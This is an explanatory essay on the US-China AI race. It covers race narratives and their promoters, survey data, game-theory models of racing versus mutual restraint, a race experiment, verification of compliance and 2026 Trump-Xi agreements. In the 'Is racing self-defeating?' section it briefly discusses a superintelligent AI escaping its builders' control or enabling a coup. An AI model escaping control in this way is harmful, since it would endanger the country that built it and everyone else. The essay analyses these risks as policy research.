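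Some people would want the United States to stay ahead even if China were not racing. Anthropic bases its case on what the Chinese Communist Party could do with powerful AI, including repressing citizens on an unprecedented scale. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, considers AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the two superpowers because of the power that comes with better models, computing power and talent. These arguments support denying China chips and protecting American models from theft much more strongly than they support speed. If China is not hurrying towards superintelligence, the United States can take more time over safety without losing its lead.

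### Who has promoted the race

*When the Chips are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu and two colleagues, traces the spread of the race narrative. Liu's article in Transformer, which draws on the same research, dates American fears to 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided that this was just a sales pitch.

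Other companies soon used the same argument. In 2018, after news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022.

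Under President Biden, the AI race became a reason to restrict chips. In 2021 a government commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Sweeping controls followed in October 2022, and Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic, was among the officials behind them. After ChatGPT came out the next month, some members of the administration became convinced that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. They saw restricting chips as the obvious way to stop China.

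Opponents of regulation also used the race as an argument. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website attacking SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response. It used the need to beat China to argue for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data.

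By May 2025, both American parties were describing AI as a race against China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing that month at which the Republican Ted Cruz insisted that America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". At the same hearing, Altman asked for sensible regulation "that does not slow us down".

Anthropic wants tighter export controls on chips and Nvidia calls such controls "misguided", yet both can support their position by describing AI as a race, so that description is a poor guide to chip policy.

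The story may still be true, since a company can profit from warning about a real danger. Yi-Ling Liu accepts that some promoters believe what they say. But the promoters' interests are a reason to check the claim against other evidence. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry to earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats when they had privileged information and stood to gain from rivalry.

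The critics also have funders. Yi-Ling Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation also supports the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist, and it funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two of the institutions that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy. It has close links with Anthropic as well. Because the article criticises several organisations close to its own funder, it is hard to argue that the funding determined its conclusions.

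### What the public thinks

Politicians who talk about a race may hope to win public support for military spending or lighter regulation. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019, describes an experiment on how Americans respond to such messages. The researchers first told every participant that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. They then gave some participants one of three short news articles:

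- One argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a senior national security official.
- One warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- One gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

The article quoting Musk lowered agreement with more investment in military AI by 27%. The other articles had little effect, including the one that quoted Hawking, so the warning about war can't be the whole explanation. The call to stay ahead may have had no effect because all the participants had already read that a race was under way. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how people respond when they first hear about a race.

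Americans did not treat racing and cooperating as opposites. On average they weakly agreed both with investing more in military AI and with working hard to cooperate with China, even though they were told that each policy had a downside. People who saw the contest as zero-sum would probably favour one policy and reject the other, but the correlation between the two answers was only −0.05.

More recent surveys find moderate support for staying ahead. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose one of the top two answers (54% versus 34%), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do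 so as those under 30.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a result close to Pew's, despite its more emphatic headline. In RAND's survey of 2,000 people, 72% rated American leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, while 77% in Pew's survey thought it at least somewhat important. The headlines differ largely because the two organisations used different cutoffs.

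Pew also found that 36% of Americans believe China is more advanced in AI than the United States, 12% believe the United States is more advanced, and a third aren't sure. Most evidence on the best models suggests that the United States is ahead, so the belief that America is losing is more common than the evidence justifies. Even so, fewer than half of Americans think it is very important for their country to lead in AI.

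Most voters also seem unwilling to give up safety rules for the sake of a lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, the polling company where Swartz is head of product. When asked to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Swartz gives no exact percentage for this majority and names no outside client for the survey. In an earlier Change Research survey, in March 2025, most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

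Voters can want America to lead and still care more about safety without contradicting themselves. The question also asked them to assume that stricter rules could make America lose its lead. Their answers therefore show what they would give up if that were true, not whether safety rules would slow American companies enough for China to overtake them.

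## The case for cooperation between rivals

The choice that Change Research gave voters, between stricter safety rules and staying ahead of China, arises only if the United States restrains itself alone. Supporters of cooperation want rivals to hold back together, so that none loses ground. Rivals can do this without sharing values or liking each other, as long as each of them, judging by its own interests, prefers some joint outcome to an unrestrained race.

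### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Such an outcome can exist and still be out of reach. Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend more and neither gains a lead. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B holds back | B races |
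|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is positive-sum, but a promise to hold back is worth little because each side would gain by breaking it.

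Now suppose that if either country races, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. This halves every payoff except the one for mutual restraint:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too (3 rather than 2). If B races, A still prefers to race (1 rather than 0.5). This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, and who go after hares if they doubt each other. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, and both countries prefer mutual restraint.

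With a disaster risk of *p*, racing alone is worth 4(1 − *p*). Once *p* exceeds 25%, this is less than the 3 each country gets if both hold back, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Each country still needs some confidence that the other will hold back. If the risk is 50% and A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, A expects 3*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing. A should therefore hold back if *q* is more than one third.

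### Is racing self-defeating?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would be a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They assume for the sake of argument, as people like Aschenbrenner do, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They then argue that these assumptions make racing dangerous in three ways.

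The first danger is war, because a government that feared for its survival might attack a rival's data centres and chip factories before the rival could finish building superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk. The government could be unaware of what superintelligence would do, but then the rival would have nobody to race against. The rival's project could stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or the government could expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

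This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a commanding lead. Fear of nuclear retaliation might still deter an attack, but Katzke and Futerman argue that a limited one, perhaps a conventional strike or a cyberattack, might look safer than permanent subordination. The attacker would still have to recognise the danger in time, and if several companies progress steadily, there might never be an obvious moment to strike.

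The second danger is losing control of the AI. A system that could defeat the world's strongest armies would also threaten the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage makes loss of control more likely, though they don't estimate how likely. Their reason is that a leader would pull that far ahead only if its AI improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. They are clearly right about how bad the outcome would be, but their argument about its likelihood is weaker, since fast progress would matter much less if control turned out to be easy.

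One of their own examples shows that this danger alone won't stop a race. An American government is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if America does not, and considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. An agreement with China would change that decision only if it lowered the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

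The third danger, which Rendall and colleagues also raised, is that whoever controlled the superintelligence could dominate their own country. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would make a coup much easier, and that a fast and secret project would leave little room for democratic oversight. This is a good reason for American voters to oppose a race, but a weaker one for governments to avoid it, because the leaders making that decision might expect to hold the power themselves. China's leaders have no democracy to protect, though they might fear the people running the system.

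The argument works best against those who expect a decisive advantage. A government that expects AI to strengthen its army gradually, or a company that wants a larger share of the market, can reject that assumption and ignore the rest of the argument.

### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* sets out when two self-interested countries would both pause. In its model, a country that pauses takes full precautions and might still build superintelligence first. Racing is faster, but if a country that races wins, there is a 15% chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a disaster was no worse than a bitter rival's success, but in this model it can be much worse. The harm from a disaster, *C*, is measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

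In a winner-take-all race between two equally capable countries, where a safe loss is worth 0, each country wins half the time and expects 0.5 if both pause. When there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, a country that races while its rival pauses wins about 82% of the time. Its expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is less than 0.5 once *C* exceeds about 1.6. Above that level, neither country gains by breaking a mutual pause.

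Pausing while the rival races requires a much higher *C*. The model's formulas give these thresholds for equal rivals:

| Conditions | Mutual pause is stable if *C* exceeds | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if *C* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser still gets 0.3, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

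Between the two thresholds, the countries are in a stag hunt, in which each does best by cooperating only if the others do too. Sharing the benefits with the loser makes a pause easier to sustain because it reduces the gain from winning. Uncertainty also makes a pause easier to sustain, because it makes a burst of speed less likely to decide the race.

A large gap between the rivals makes a joint pause harder. Suppose uncertainty is low and the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader would then pause even if the laggard raced, as long as *C* were above 1.4. The laggard would race even if the leader paused, unless *C* were above 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. So a leader that wants a joint pause may have to offer the laggard something.

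The 15% risk is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers. At 5%, with equal rivals, low uncertainty and the winner taking all, a mutual pause would be stable only if *C* exceeded about 2.9. Governments act on what they believe about the risk, and the paper argues that their concern is rising. Its evidence includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

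Fudenberg and Koh change these conditions by letting rivals watch each other and respond. If a company knows its rival will start racing as soon as it does, it can't expect to gain a lead by breaking the agreement, only the extra profit from both companies developing faster.

In the simplest version of the model, a company's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's AI improves. Safety research advances at a fraction *g* of full development speed. If both companies race rather than keep pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). Restraint is an equilibrium if the risk of disaster per unit of time, once AI has outpaced safety research, is at least that large. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the risk must be at least 0.5. If β is 1.8, so that each company's progress does nearly twice as much harm to the other, the minimum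 falls to 0.1.

Fiercer competition can therefore make restraint easier to sustain, because two companies that mostly take profits from each other gain little by speeding up together. But racing remains an equilibrium until the risk exceeds (1 − *g*)α, which is 1 in both examples, so the companies could still end up in a race that both would rather avoid.

Companies would give up less by limiting AI development to the pace of safety research than by pausing permanently, since they could continue to develop AI as safety improves. But if AI is already far ahead of safety, the leader in this model keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. So restraint would need to start before the gap grew too wide.

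### A race between people

These models assume that rivals calculate their interests correctly. To test how people behave, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 online participants, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of the game's currency. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. This risk rose with how often they had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on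 the group.

The results supported neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose unsafe development significantly less often than those facing 60%. Players' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. The rules may partly explain the first result. One unsafe round was enough to beat a rival who always played safe, and in a nine-round race it carried a setback risk of 10% for the 90% group and about 7% for the 60% group.

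When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. One would expect this in a stag hunt, where a country races if it thinks the other will, but it doesn't prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

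The evidence that falling behind leads to recklessness is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, those who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (*p* = 0.048 and *p* = 0.113). When a player had just chosen unsafe development and their rival had not, the estimated effect was reversed.

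A setback in this game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. This could make real competitors more reckless than the players, since others would bear part of the harm. It could also make them more willing to cooperate, since each one's recklessness would endanger the other. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

### Detecting a secret race

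A country could sign an agreement and then race in secret, as NIPP expects China to do. Katzke and Futerman reply that checks needn't be perfect. In a stag hunt, each side wants to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will, and a one-third chance was enough in the example above.

That example made being left behind only a little worse than racing together. If A's payoff for holding back alone were −10 instead of 0.5, A would need to be 92% confident that B would hold back too. Katzke and Futerman build their case on the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. That would make being left behind very bad, so their assumption also means that an agreement would need much better checks.

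Rivals can check some parts of each other's AI development fairly easily. Training the most capable models currently takes enormous data centres, which satellites can see. Governments can also monitor electricity use and chip supplies, and learn more from whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices built into chips. Satellite monitoring has the advantage of revealing little that a rival couldn't already discover. Katzke and Futerman cite Coe and Vaynman's research on why arms control is rare, which found that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often expose military secrets.

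Checking what a data centre is doing is much harder. Satellite images can't show whether it is running a forbidden training run or ordinary commercial work, or who is renting the chips. Better algorithms could also let developers use smaller data centres or spread training over many sites, which Katzke and Futerman acknowledge would make control harder. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI, but this seems doubtful because the companies closest to superintelligence are trying to reach it by improving the general-purpose models they sell.

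Inspectors also need to detect cheating quickly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that races unnoticed for six months while its rival moves at half speed gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. At moderate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if cheating is detected soon enough. They suggest that companies could speed up detection by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, follow their work before release. Governments would find this much harder to arrange, because they would be giving a rival's inspectors access to technology with military uses.

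### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Neither measure limits what either country can build. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

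It is unclear whether the United States and China have held another round of the dialogue since. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising another exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council as promising one "in November 2026". On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two countries to exchange ideas on testing advanced models before release.

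Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. It mentions no session of the dialogue. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work. Bessent also said that American labs needed to keep their lead over China. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and Trump opposed global rules on AI.

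These agreements show that the two governments can cooperate when they give up little by doing so. An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and regular talks could correct each side's false beliefs about what the other is building. That would be useful in a stag hunt, where false beliefs can start a race. But a country can promise to report accidents without slowing its AI development, so the promise is weak evidence that it would accept a limit on its AI.

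### What employees of AI companies have asked for

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the signers asked the US government to support international work on the tools that a joint slowdown would require. This is a sensible first request, because companies that distrust each other need a way to check on each other before they can safely slow down.

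Restraint that benefits rivals may harm others. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established AI companies. An agreement to slow down could do the same if it kept out smaller competitors or raised prices for customers. Its supporters would need to show that the reduction in risk outweighed these harms, and that the limits applied only to the most dangerous development.
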